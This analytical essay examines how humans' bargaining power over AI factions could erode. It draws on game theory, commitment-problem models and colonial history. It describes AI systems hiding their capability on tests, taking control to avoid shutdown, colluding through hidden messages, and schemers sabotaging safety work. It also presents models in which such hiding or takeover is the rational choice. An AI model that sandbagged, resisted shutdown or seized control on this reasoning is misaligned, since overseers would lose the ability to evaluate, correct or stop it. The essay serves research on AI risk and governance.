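Some human contributions keep their full value until AI can do the last essential task, so a yearly survey of dependence on humans might show no change until it was too late. Counting the essential tasks that AI can't yet do would give more warning. In the design-and-checking example, the count would fall from two to one while dependence on humans was still complete.

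Acting on an indicator gives others a reason to manipulate it. If a government limited AI companies whose sites could run without staff, a company could post one guard at each site and report them all as staffed.

AI also does a growing share of the measuring. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an AI reviewed the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI's answers to a checklist further reassured METR. The AI review works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing and the reviewing AI has no interest in the result.

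### Why an AI might hide its ability

Mohseni proves that a natural safety rule can make capability tests useless. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they can't tell aligned AIs from misaligned ones and the misaligned ones are too dangerous. An AI that shows its ability then loses V, the value it would have gained by continuing. An AI that hides its ability gives up some value to do so, but keeps V unless evaluators catch it, which happens with probability η. The AI is better off hiding whenever it gives up less than (1 − η)V by doing so.

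If V is 50 and evaluators catch 30 percent of the AIs that hide, hiding gains an AI 35 on average and loses it 5, so every highly capable AI hides. Evaluators would have to catch more than 90 percent before honesty became the better choice. If 20 percent of AIs are highly capable, about 15 percent of those that look weak after testing are highly capable too, so people learn very little from the test.

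Aligned AIs have at least as much reason to hide as misaligned ones, because they value the good they would do for people if they kept operating. Concealment is therefore not evidence of misalignment.

The proof requires highly capable AIs to be fairly rare, since otherwise people would stop trusting weak results and might halt the AIs that produced them too. It also assumes that the AI wants to continue, since an AI that didn't mind stopping would have no reason to hide its capability. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt should not depend on capability alone.

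Some of the behaviors a model would need to hide its ability on tests have already been observed. Mohseni cites 2025 research in which language models deliberately underperformed on capability tests when researchers set them up to do so. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers also reported models that remarked in their written reasoning that a task looked like a test. Noticing a test is different from underperforming on it, but a model that couldn't tell tests from ordinary work would have to hide its ability all the time, which would have serious drawbacks. In November 2026, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi named deliberate underperformance as a worry about OpenAI's newest model, which he thought was very good at pleasing an AI grader, though this was his impression rather than a measurement.

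A faction could fake dependence too. If people would halt any AI that could manage without them, a self-sufficient faction might keep its repair crews on the payroll and report breakdowns that its own machines could have fixed. To keep up this pretence through a withdrawal drill of three months without staff, the faction would have to let its own sites fail and stay offline until the crews came back. With the numbers above, the faction would do better to stop pretending once the lost output is worth more than 35. A short drill might cause too little loss to expose the faction, while a long one would also hurt the people who rely on what those sites produce.

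## When humans stop being a party and become what is fought over

A player in a bargain has something the others can't get without its consent, while a prize is something they can take or divide without asking. Suppose two AI factions want the same copper mine. If only the miners know how to keep the tunnels from flooding, each faction has to make them an offer. If either faction could run the mine with its own machines, the factions would bargain or fight with each other, and the miners would have no say in the result.

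People can be a party to a conflict in one respect and part of what is fought over in another. A faction could seize an engineer's house and the power station where she works, but it could hardly seize what she knows. Factions might leave a group alone if it has nothing they want and they don't need its help. People are in most danger when no faction needs their help but they still occupy land or consume electricity that a faction could use.

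Rivalry between factions can make people a party to the bargaining even if they add nothing to what an AI produces, because their help might decide which faction wins. People who hope to play AIs off against each other are relying on this.

### A contest that takes 51 units to win

Suppose the world contains 100 units of strength, and any side with at least 51 wins. Parties can combine their strength. Game theorists often measure how much each party matters by its Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If the parties join one at a time, one of them decides the outcome by raising the total to at least 51. A party's Shapley value is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is the one that decides.

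If two factions have strengths of 45 and 40 and humans have 15, no party can win alone, but any two can win together. The second party to join a coalition therefore makes it a winning one. Each party joins second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Humans then have as much bargaining power as a faction three times as strong.

When the stronger faction has 50 units, the weaker faction 41 and humans 9, the weaker faction and humans have only 50 together, so no side can win without the stronger faction. The stronger faction decides the outcome in the four of six joining orders where it joins second or third. Humans decide it in only one, where the stronger faction joins first and they join second. When the split is 60, 30 and 10, the stronger faction wins alone and human help is worth nothing.

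| Faction A | Faction B | Humans | Who can win | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40 | 15 | Any two | 1/3 |
| 49 | 49 | 2 | Any two | 1/3 |
| 49 | 36 | 15 | Any two | 1/3 |
| 50 | 41 | 9 | A with either of the others | 1/6 |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | A with either of the others | 1/6 |
| 51 | 34 | 15 | A alone | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | A alone | 0 |

The human value falls in steps, and the timing of those steps does not depend on human strength alone. Humans have 15 units in four of the rows, yet their value is 1/3 in two of them, 1/6 in another and 0 in the last. If faction A started with 49 units and faction B with 36, and A gained one unit a year from B, humans would go from equal partners to having no bargaining power in two years without losing any units. When the two factions are evenly matched, humans have the same value with 2 units as with 15.

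Having more rivals doesn't always help either. Suppose three factions hold 30, 30 and 25 units, and humans hold 15. Any two factions have at least 55 units and win, while humans and one faction have at most 45 and lose. Humans therefore never decide the outcome, even though no faction can win alone.

Real conflicts seldom have an exact threshold. Suppose instead that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. If faction A has a strength of 60, faction B 30 and humans 10, A would win about 67 percent of the time if humans stayed out, 70 percent if they helped A, and 60 percent if they joined B. Human help would still be worth having, although its Shapley value under an exact threshold is zero. The steps are realistic only if a small lead makes victory almost certain, for example because the leader can disable its rivals before they respond. Nobody knows how close a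 conflict between AI factions would be to that case.

It also matters how long humans would have two factions to choose between. *The polarity problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models a first powerful AI that attacks any later one as soon as it can. The first AI ends up alone if preparing its attack takes less time than the second AI's lag plus the time the second AI needs to build a defence. With average times of 6 days for the attack, 60 for the lag and 3 for the defence, a single survivor is almost certain in the model. With 30 days for the attack and 15 for the lag, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. These figures are only illustrations, but in the first case humans would have lost their position as a swing ally (a weak party whose support decides which of two stronger rivals wins) before they could use it.

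Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still think several AIs would be safer than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. A single AI would then have a 10 percent chance of being friendly, but if there were many, about a tenth would be on the human side. These friendly AIs would add to human strength in the voting example, and humans might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war between AIs could kill people whom no faction meant to harm.

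### How high rivals would bid

When AIs compete for human help, the human share rises, but only up to a limit. Mohseni considers several AIs bidding for humans who can work with only one of them. The winner produces its full output, and each loser produces the fraction θ that it can manage without humans. If an AI could make 100 units with people and 60 without, it would bid up to 40 percent of the resources, because giving up more would leave it worse off than losing. Another bidder forces it to offer that much. A single AI with all the bargaining weight might give people only enough to keep them working.

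However many AIs bid, they would offer humans at most 1 − θ of the total. If the AIs could make 95 of 100 units without people, even a hundred rival bidders would offer no more than 5 percent. According to Mohseni, this is because competition sets the price of what humans supply but doesn't create demand for it. Several AIs may also count as only one bidder if they are copies of the same model or one developer runs them.

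A faction at war might offer people more for their help than they add to its output, because the loser might not keep anything. Suppose people add nothing to output, but a faction wins 60 percent of the time with their help and 40 percent of the time when its rival has it. A faction would then give them up to a third of what it won, because a 60 percent chance of keeping two thirds is worth the same as a 40 percent chance of keeping everything. This still fits Mohseni's limit if θ includes the output a faction expects to lose through defeat. But this θ would rise to 1 once one faction won or the two made peace. People would also have to collect their third after the victory, from a winner with no remaining rival.

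Competition can also help people when none of the AIs shares their aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI systems, each of which prefers its maker's drugs. The biases cancel out, so the average of the AIs' aims matches the doctor's aim of treating patients well. In one version of the model, the user tries every AI and then chooses the most useful. An AI that misleads her too much loses her to a competitor, and she ends up about as well off as with a perfectly aligned AI.

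The result requires the user's aims to lie close to some weighted mixture of the AIs' aims. To test whether this is plausible, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under an instruction that represented the human's values. They then had it judge the same scenarios under 100 reworded versions of the instruction, which represented imperfectly aligned AIs. The best mixture of these 100 sets of judgments was substantially closer to the original judgments than any single set was.

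The errors in that test could cancel out because they differed from one AI to the next. If every faction wants the same farmland for its own purposes, no mixture of their aims gives any weight to the people it feeds. The model also assumes that the user makes the final decision and that the AIs want to influence it, which makes her a player from the start. The result is therefore more relevant to buying AI services today than to factions that could act without permission.

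### Thompson's superintelligences

Economists have long studied why strong rulers don't take everything from weak subjects. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies their answers to an AI that far exceeds human abilities and puts no weight on human welfare. The AI wants something people own, such as zinc for making paperclips, and buys it if a government can punish theft at a reasonable cost. Thompson then removes that protection and considers three worse situations.

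In the first, several superintelligences each control an area, and people can move between them. An AI that takes everything gets a large sum once, but people then leave with their productive capacity. It can instead take a little each year and keep them. Let S be the gain from taking everything, s the yearly gain after people have left, and T the yearly gain from taking a little. The AI values each unit it will get next year at δ units today, where δ is between 0 and 1. Thompson shows that it takes only a little if

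δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, s is 20 and T is 40, the AI restrains itself when δ is at least 0.75. Thompson expects superintelligences to be patient, because they could back themselves up and would have no natural lifespan.

In the second situation, one superintelligence rules alone and people have nowhere to go. It still loses something by taking everything, because people who expect to lose their zinc stop producing it. The same inequality therefore determines whether the AI taxes people or robs them. This is the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has an interest in its prosperity. Thompson extends it to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would feed and educate slaves and give them medical care if that raised their output.

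Humans make no decisions in the second model. They are a prize, and their welfare depends on whether their owner wants to keep them productive.

In the last situation, the AI has no long-term stake and only one chance to take what it wants. People act first, and in Thompson's model they produce only enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, so it has to pay in advance for more. It pays if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. For example, if the zinc is worth 80 to it on delivery and spending its effort elsewhere is worth 50 now, it pays as long as it values a unit at delivery at 0.625 units today or more. People then deliver, because otherwise the AI would come and take what little they had. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's study of traders and bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

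Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

### An AI that can replace the people it taxes

Thompson's three situations all depend on human output being worth having. He defends this with comparative advantage, but his argument, like Noah Smith's, does not hold when the AI could make better use of the land and energy that keep people alive.

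Thompson's AI can trade with people, steal from them, tax them or ignore them, but it can't replace them. Suppose it could put machines on the same land for an initial cost of 100, and the machines would yield 50 a year from the second year. The other numbers are as before.

| What the AI does | Total value if δ = 0.5 | Total value if δ = 0.9 | Total value if δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes people for 40 a year | 80 | 400 | 4,000 |
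| Takes 100, then 20 a year | 120 | 280 | 2,080 |
| Takes 100, pays 100 for machines, then gets 50 a year | 50 | 450 | 4,950 |

Without the last row, a patient AI taxes people and an impatient one robs them. With it, the impatient AI still robs them, but the patient one replaces them with machines because it can wait for the returns. In Thompson's model, patience protects people only while they produce enough to support themselves and still pay more in tax than machines could earn in their place.

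The other two protections weaken in the same way. People can flee to a rival only if the rival has a use for them, and a threat to stop producing zinc has little effect on an AI with its own zinc plant. Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people through side effects such as pollution, and suggests that they could pay it to pollute less. But if the AI doesn't rely on anything people make, they would probably have nothing to pay with. His model therefore best fits a period when AIs are already stronger than people but still can't replace them.

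### Whether rival AIs would settle with each other

People who doubt that humans could play AIs off against each other expect the AIs to make a deal among themselves. The AIs could do this without liking each other, as long as they can negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than with people.

A small nation might offer to guide one of two colonial powers to the best harbors in return for protection. If it meets that power's envoys twice a year while the two powers' diplomats meet every week, the first power can soon use the offer to get a concession elsewhere. The second power, which has more to give, hears of the offer and makes a better one. By the time the small nation's representatives return, the powers may have divided the harbors between them. The nation's offer was worth accepting, but the nation had no part in the talks where the powers compared it with the alternatives.

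AIs might have further advantages that diplomats lack. They could inspect each other's code to check a promise, or hide messages in ordinary text. They might jointly build a new AI that pursued a blend of their aims and hand power to it, which would settle how to divide the gains. Very capable AIs might also reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices without communicating. People couldn't take part in such arrangements unless they could write down their values precisely enough to include them in the blend, and nobody has worked out how to do that.

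The main reply is that a faction could gain more by informing on the others. Suppose five factions plan to seize 100 units and share them equally, with a 70 percent chance of success. Each expects 14 units, so people could win one over by credibly offering it 15 to expose the plan. With only two factions, each would expect 35, so the offer would have to exceed that. By this calculation, larger conspiracies are easier to break.

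People also have some advantages in making offers. They can make them openly and back them with contracts and courts, while conspirators who plan to break the law have to rely on each other's word. A single government could make an offer without the rest of humanity. An AI that gained little from additional resources might accept a modest payment.

But informing is worth a reward only if people can act on the information, and they might not be able to tell a true accusation from one that a faction invented to get rid of a rival. A government would also have to promise a large payment to a machine that had been plotting against it. And the factions don't have to trust each other if each can still hurt the others after they win.

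The voting example suggests when the reply works. If the stronger faction has 45 votes, the weaker faction 40 and humans 15, the two factions can agree to split everything 55 to 45, but humans can offer the weaker faction 60 and still keep 40. No division is stable, because two of the parties can always find another they both prefer. At 50, 41 and 9, humans can join a winning side only if the stronger faction accepts them, and the weaker faction can make the stronger one a rival offer. At 60, 30 and 10, the stronger faction doesn't need a deal with anyone. A conspiracy is therefore most vulnerable while the factions are closely matched and humans can still shut them down.

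### Replaceable partners in the laboratory

The 50, 41 and 9 example has the same structure as an experiment in Murnighan and Roth (1980), *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining*. In the experiment, 250 male students bargained in groups of three to seven. One player in each group owned a right shoe, and each of the others owned a left shoe. A single shoe was worth nothing and a pair sold for 100 points, so the owner of the right shoe had to be part of any deal but needed only one partner. Each group made ten deals, without knowing beforehand how many there would be.

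| Possible partners | Owner's average, no messages allowed | Owner's average, messages allowed | Owner's average overall | Shapley value of the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.8 | 57.7 | 62.8 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 83.2 | 71.8 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| 6 | 95.4 | 78.8 | 87.1 | 85.7 |

With two possible partners, the owner kept 62.8 of the 100 points on average, leaving about 19 for each of the others. With six, the owner kept 87.1 and the others averaged about 2 each. The Shapley value predicted the overall averages fairly well, though the differences between games with three, four and five partners were not significant.

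The owner's average also rose less when the players could exchange messages. It was 70.6 on the first deal with or without messages, but by the tenth it had risen to 86.8 in groups that could not exchange them and only 73.4 in groups that could. Left-shoe owners used messages to agree on limits to what they would accept. They seldom blocked the owner completely, but in the groups of five and seven, the owner's payoffs tended to be lower when they sent more of these messages.

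A faction that could win with the help of any one of several partners would be in the owner's position. Six countries that each offered it a power grid might get very little, and even less if the faction controlled the networks they used to talk to each other. The comparison is limited, though, because the students were anonymous and played for points. The owner also couldn't seize or make a left shoe, so the experiment covers only the period when the faction still needs somebody's consent.

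### Native nations between empires

For about sixty years, the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of five and later six nations south of Lake Ontario, lived between the French and English empires and could choose which to side with. In the summer of 1701 they made peace at Montreal with New France and its native allies, and renewed their ties with the English at Albany. They then stayed out of much of the fighting between the empires. Both empires sent gifts, and each had to worry that bad treatment would drive the confederacy to the other.

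The nations around the Great Lakes called the French governor Onontio and expected him to settle quarrels and supply goods. France had few settlers there and needed the nations' warriors and furs, so he usually did.

British troops took Montreal in September 1760, and France gave up its claim to the region by treaty in February 1763. General Jeffery Amherst, the British commander, cut back the gifts in 1761, before the treaty, and restricted supplies of gunpowder, which hunters needed. Terms that had lasted for two generations got worse within about a year of the French surrender, though the nations still had their warriors, furs and land. In the voting example, they had moved from the first row to the last because one of their two possible partners was gone.

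The nations of the Great Lakes and the Ohio country responded with Pontiac's War. In the spring and summer of 1763 they captured eight British forts, and they besieged Detroit from May to October. The war killed about 450 soldiers and a similar number of civilians. It did not drive the British out, but they restored some of the gifts and took up part of Onontio's role as mediator. In October 1763 the Crown also closed the land west of the Appalachians to settlers, though it enforced the ban poorly. The nations had lost the leverage that came from competition between France and Britain, but they regained some by showing how much harm they could do.

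The Haudenosaunee remained a party to negotiations for longer, partly at the expense of others. At Fort Stanwix in 1768 they sold Britain a large area south of the Ohio River, where the Shawnee hunted.

After American independence, Native nations again had two powers to choose between. Britain ceded the Ohio country to the United States in the treaty of 1783 without consulting the nations that lived there, but British officials in Canada kept supplying them as a barrier against the Americans. At the end of the War of 1812, British negotiators asked for a Native state between the two powers, then dropped the demand. The peace treaty of December 1814 left the nations without a rival power to turn to, and Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830.

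Adelman and Aron (1999) find the same pattern across the continent in *From borderlands to borders*, which compares frontiers in what became Canada, the United States and Mexico. They use "borderlands" only for zones that rival colonial powers contested, and argue that the rivalry gave native peoples room to negotiate. That room shrank when the powers agreed on borders.

### Privileges that outlasted the rivalry

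Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico at war with the Aztec Empire, did much better. It fought Hernán Cortés in 1519 and then allied with him, and thousands of its soldiers helped the Spanish take the Aztec capital in August 1521. The victory removed the enemy that had made Tlaxcala so valuable to Spain, yet the Crown kept Tlaxcala out of the *encomienda*, a system that gave individual Spaniards the tribute and labor of native communities. Tlaxcalan nobles also continued to run the local council. In 1591, 400 Tlaxcalan families moved north to settle the frontier in return for written privileges, including exemption from tribute.

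Spain broke or eroded some of its promises to Tlaxcala, and epidemics killed most of the Tlaxcalans. But Tlaxcala kept a separate status for most of the three centuries of Spanish rule, so a swing ally doesn't always lose what it was promised as soon as its side wins.

Spain still had uses for the Tlaxcalans, so gratitude can't be the whole explanation. They were settlers and soldiers on a frontier where Spaniards were scarce, and their loyalty was an example to other native states. The Crown also had a reason to uphold their privileges against its own colonists, who might otherwise have grown too powerful. In Mohseni's terms, Spain still depended on the Tlaxcalans after the bidding had ended.

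### Poland and other buffer states

Rivals can settle a quarrel by dividing someone else's territory, as they did with Poland. In 1772 Austria and Prussia were worried about Russia's gains in a war with the Ottoman Empire. The three powers avoided a conflict by each taking a piece of Poland, which lost more than a quarter of its territory. Its parliament approved the loss the next year under military pressure, although the powers didn't need its consent.

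Poland then tried to use the rivalry. It signed a defensive alliance with Prussia in March 1790 and adopted a stronger constitution in 1791. Russia invaded in 1792, and Prussia refused to help. In January 1793, less than three years after the alliance, Prussia and Russia agreed to take further shares of Poland. In 1795, after a failed uprising, Russia, Prussia and Austria took the rest, 23 years after the first partition. Prussia had found that it gained more from an agreement with Russia than from keeping its promise to Poland, as critics of playing AIs off against each other would expect.

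The powers that divided Africa didn't need a war among themselves either. Fourteen governments met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 to agree on rules for trade and for claiming territory in Africa. No African state took part. Europeans controlled perhaps a tenth of the continent when the scramble began and about nine tenths by 1914.

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied the states that existed after 1816, including those that survived, rather than only a few famous disasters. She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to disappear. Both rivals might prefer to leave the buffer alone, but each fears that the other will take it first. The same fear could lead an AI faction to seize a power station that it would otherwise have left in neutral human hands.

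Some buffer states survived. Britain and France agreed in 1896 to keep their troops out of central Siam, now Thailand, because each preferred a gap between their colonies to a shared border. Siam lost its outlying territories but stayed independent, partly because of an agreement that Britain and France could have changed.

Fazal also found that states almost stopped dying by conquest after 1945, and credits a norm against conquest that the United States supported. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. A similar norm could protect people living among AI factions, but only if some party was strong enough to enforce it and had a reason to do so.

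### Where the comparisons fail

Most of the conquered peoples in these cases could still do work that their conquerors wanted. Polish peasants grew grain and paid taxes under Russian, Prussian and Austrian rule, much as in Thompson's model of a single ruler, and most Poles survived even though their state ceased to exist. An AI faction that could do without human labor would not have this reason to keep people alive, so these cases probably make losing player status look less harmful than it would be.

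These historical cases may also make the change look slower than it would be with AI. Amherst's letters took weeks to cross the Atlantic, and Prussia took almost three years to go from Poland's ally to one of its partitioners. AI factions could negotiate a division in hours, although they would still need time to move machines and take over physical sites.

Other differences favor people. European empires already existed and had their own armies when they reached the Great Lakes, and the nations there could not have prevented those empires from forming. The Haudenosaunee could use the balance between France and Britain but had very little power to create it. AI factions would start inside data centers that people own. Developers decide how many AI systems to run and which of them can communicate, and governments can restrict both, so people have some influence over how many rivals there are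 and how evenly matched they are.

An AI's needs may also differ from an empire's. Settlers sought farmland and navigable rivers because they had to eat and travel. An AI faction might care more about electricity, metals and cooling water, and leave a fishing village alone for decades while it fought over a dam. The people living beside the dam would become part of what is fought over much sooner, unless the faction still needed them to run it.

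## Why promises made now may not bind a stronger AI later

While a faction still needs people, it can promise to treat them well after it stops needing them. The promise might be sincere, but people would have to rely on it when they could no longer enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

### Why bargaining ends in war

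War is puzzling because it destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. If they could guess roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that division beforehand and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that a settlement both sides prefer to war exists under very broad conditions, and asked why leaders fail to reach it. Sometimes each side hides how strong it is, hoping for better terms, and one demands too much. In other cases both know enough to find a settlement, but one can't bind itself to keep it.

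Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that hidden information is a poor explanation for some wars. Seventy of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, long enough for each side to learn what the other could do. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew surer of his aims and therefore more willing to fight. Better tests of AI might likewise fail to keep the peace, because if they showed beyond doubt that a faction would soon escape every human check, people would have more reason to act at once.

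Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war. A side that is growing stronger can try to keep the peace by compensating the other side now for what it will lose later. If it can't give up enough now, it has to promise the rest for later, when it will be strong enough to refuse. The declining side expects this and may prefer to fight now, despite the losses. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would rather have a guarantee than a war, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

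### A two-year example

In a simple example, humans and an AI divide a pie of 1 this year and another pie of 1 next year. Either side can force a showdown, which reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes everything from then on. Humans would have a 0.7 chance of winning a showdown now, but only a 0.2 chance next year, after more progress in AI.

Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to humans. The most the AI can offer them this year to keep the peace is the whole pie, which is worth 1. Next year, fighting would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to them, so the AI will offer no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to humans, so they fight now.

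The AI would have preferred to avoid the showdown, from which it expects only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. If it could bind itself to give humans the whole pie this year and 0.4 next year, they would get 1.4 and it would get 0.6, so both would do better. But next year it could offer 0.1 instead, and humans would have to take it.

If the human chance of winning fell only to 0.5, a showdown next year would be worth 0.4. Peace would then be worth up to 1.4, so humans would keep the peace.

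A winner would probably keep its gains for much longer than a year, and AI might make the economy grow quickly. The last two columns of the table therefore use a later pie of 5 instead of 1.

| Human chance of winning later | Fighting now, later pie of 1 | Peace at best, later pie of 1 | Fighting now, later pie of 5 | Peace at best, later pie of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
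| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.55 | 4.1 | 4.15 |

With a later pie of 5, even a fall in humans' chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5 leads to a showdown, because the AI can offer them only a share of this year's small pie in exchange for peace. Growth that would let the AI support humans with a small fraction of its wealth can therefore make them less willing to give up their leverage. The effect is weaker if people mainly want enough to live well, since they would gain less from winning a huge pie. It disappears if they could win only by destroying the technology that made the pie grow.

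A more damaging showdown would keep the peace without improving its terms. If fighting reduced humans' payoff by 0.5, a showdown now would be worth 0.9 to them and one next year would not be worth starting. They would therefore accept the whole pie this year and nothing afterwards.

Doubt about the future makes peace easier. Humans might think their chance of winning could stay at 0.7, which would make a showdown next year worth 0.6 to them. Peace is then worth more than fighting now unless they think their chance of winning is more than 60 percent likely to fall to 0.2. Patell and Guest make a similar point about states that fear an American lead in AI. These states may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them, so a modest reassurance might be enough. But people who doubt that a faction will outgrow them could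 be wrong, and would then have kept the peace until they had nothing left to bargain with.

### Concessions that change the next bargain

Powell finds the same mechanism when two sides bargain over something that affects their future power, as Israel and its neighbours did over the Golan Heights. An AI faction might ask for a power station, a robot factory or legal rights in return for a medicine. Humans could gain from the trade this year and still lose overall, because the concession would make the faction's next demand harder to refuse.

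Other concessions, such as control of an AI's off switch, are all or nothing. Powell argues that a dispute over something indivisible doesn't explain war on its own, because fighting destroys resources and some agreement would leave both sides better off. The two sides could draw lots for the switch, for instance, if each trusted the other to accept the result.

Peace also costs money if people have to stay armed to protect it. Powell describes a separate reason for war, in which a state decides that removing a threat would cost less than deterring it forever. If people spent 5 percent of their output each year guarding against a faction, they would spend a full year's output in twenty years. They might come to prefer a showdown that they expected to cost half a year's output, even if the faction had kept every promise so far.

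### Halting an AI that could have helped

Mohseni studies a two-period version in which people can stop the move to a more capable, independent AI instead of fighting it. If people halt after the first period, both sides keep the payoffs of the first agreement. If development continues, the two sides make a new agreement, in which the AI may need people less and have more bargaining weight. People halt if they expect the new agreement to leave them worse off than the old one.

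Halting can leave both sides worse off. In one of Mohseni's examples, the AI cares strongly about people (α = 0.8) and they have a strong position in the first period, so they get all the resources and a payoff of about 0.95. By the second period, the AI is fifty times as capable and resources are far more productive in human hands. If people then got 40 percent of the resources, their payoff would rise to about 0.98, and the AI would have 60 percent, after having nothing for its own goal in the first period. But if the AI no longer needed people and had all the bargaining weight, their payoff would be only about 0.13. People expect this and halt, so neither side gets the better outcome.

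Mohseni tried many combinations of independence and bargaining weight for the second period. When the AI didn't care about people at all (α = 0), people halted in 65 percent of the combinations, leaving both sides worse off. With α = 0.8, this rose to 86 percent. An AI that cares about people gives them better terms in the first period, so they have more to lose by going on. The share fell to 43 percent at α = 0.99 and was zero from 0.998. The numbers depend on the units and ranges in the example, but they show that partial alignment can make the commitment problem worse.

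If the AI could bind itself in the first period to giving people a share in the second, people would halt its development only when no later deal could leave both sides better off. Mohseni warns that such a commitment would have to hold against an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it. Its terms would also be negotiated, so people would get better ones while they still had leverage.

The halting model assumes that halting is possible and that someone decides on behalf of humanity. If one country stopped its AI and another carried on, the first would lose the benefits and still not keep its old position. A government that expected this might not halt even if it thought the later terms would be bad.

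### Why AI may be a harder case than states

According to Mohseni's summary, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* that information failures and commitment problems are unusually likely between humans and AI. There are good reasons to believe this, since an AI may hide what it can do and its power could grow much faster than a country's usually does.

An AI's goals may also change. Patell and Guest point out that a government's promise can fail because its leaders are replaced or because power changes what they want. An AI developer can replace a model within months, and the new one might have different goals. An honest faction could promise to protect people and then build a successor without that commitment. People would have little reason to rely on the promise unless the faction could also show how it would control what it built.

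Reputation would be a weaker reason to keep promises than it is between states. A country that breaks a treaty may find that others refuse to sign the next one, but a faction that had defeated its rivals and no longer needed people would have nobody left whose trust mattered to it.

### The AI has reasons to distrust people too

Humans also have a commitment problem, because they can switch an AI off, retrain it or take back what they gave it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward in each period until humans shut it down. The AI can accept the risk of shutdown, or it can take control, which always succeeds in the model but carries a one-time penalty.

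Suppose the AI values next period's reward at 99 percent of today's, and humans have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down in each period. Its expected reward is about 50 units if it stays under human control, and 99 units minus whatever it loses in the takeover if it takes control. It therefore gains by confronting humans unless it would lose more than about 49 units in the takeover. If humans could credibly promise to cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1 percent, the AI would expect about 91 units without a conflict, and a loss of 8 units would be enough to deter it.

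Saklakov also proves that peace can't last in the model if the AI would lose nothing by confronting humans, because they would expect an attack and shut it down first. A promise not to shut the AI down could prevent this, but people who kept it would give up some of their leverage. They might be able to promise less, such as to store the AI's files instead of deleting them, so that the AI would lose less in a shutdown. A real takeover could also fail, which makes peace easier than in the model.

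### Deals with AIs too weak to take over

An AI that expects a successor to replace it has a commitment problem much like the one humans have, since it is also losing power. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes bargaining with such AIs. Schemers secretly work towards their own goals while appearing to cooperate, and "early" schemers have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future, either by themselves or through a successor.

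An early schemer has few good alternatives to a deal with humans. It could sabotage safety research so that a later AI can take over, but the later AI may have different goals and owes it nothing. It could secretly try to shape the later AI's goals, but its own developers failed to give it the goals they wanted, even with far more freedom to experiment. Humans can negotiate with it openly now, whereas the later AI doesn't exist yet and so can't promise it anything.

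Humans and an early AI could both gain a lot from a deal. Suppose the future is worth 100 units in total, and that without a deal a later AI can expect 30 of them, humans 69 and the early AI 1. If the early AI's help cut the later AI's expected share to 20, humans could give the early AI 3 units and still have 77. If the early AI thought humans had a 50 percent chance of keeping their word, the 3 units would be worth 1.5 to it, and it would accept. At a 30 percent chance they would be worth 0.9, and it would refuse. Humans could offer more to make up for the doubt, but Redwood Research notes that an implausibly generous offer may itself be hard to believe.

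Courts would not enforce the AI's side of a contract, so Redwood Research suggests that the developer donate money for the AI's interests to a foundation whose trustees would represent it. The trustees would invest most of the money until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side, perhaps years later, with better tools for reading its motives. The AI would then have to trust the trustees more than the developer. It would also have a stake in humans staying in control, because it would be paid only if they did.

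### Paying for what people can check at once

A trade in which one side delivers later requires trust that neither side has earned. People could start with trades that both sides can complete quickly, and use them to build a record of keeping promises.

| What people might buy from an AI | When they could check it |
|---|---|
| A demonstration of an ability it had hidden | At once |
| The location of a security flaw it knows about | Within hours or days |
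| Its best work on research that is hard to judge | Perhaps not for years |
| A promise not to seize power | Never with certainty while it still could |

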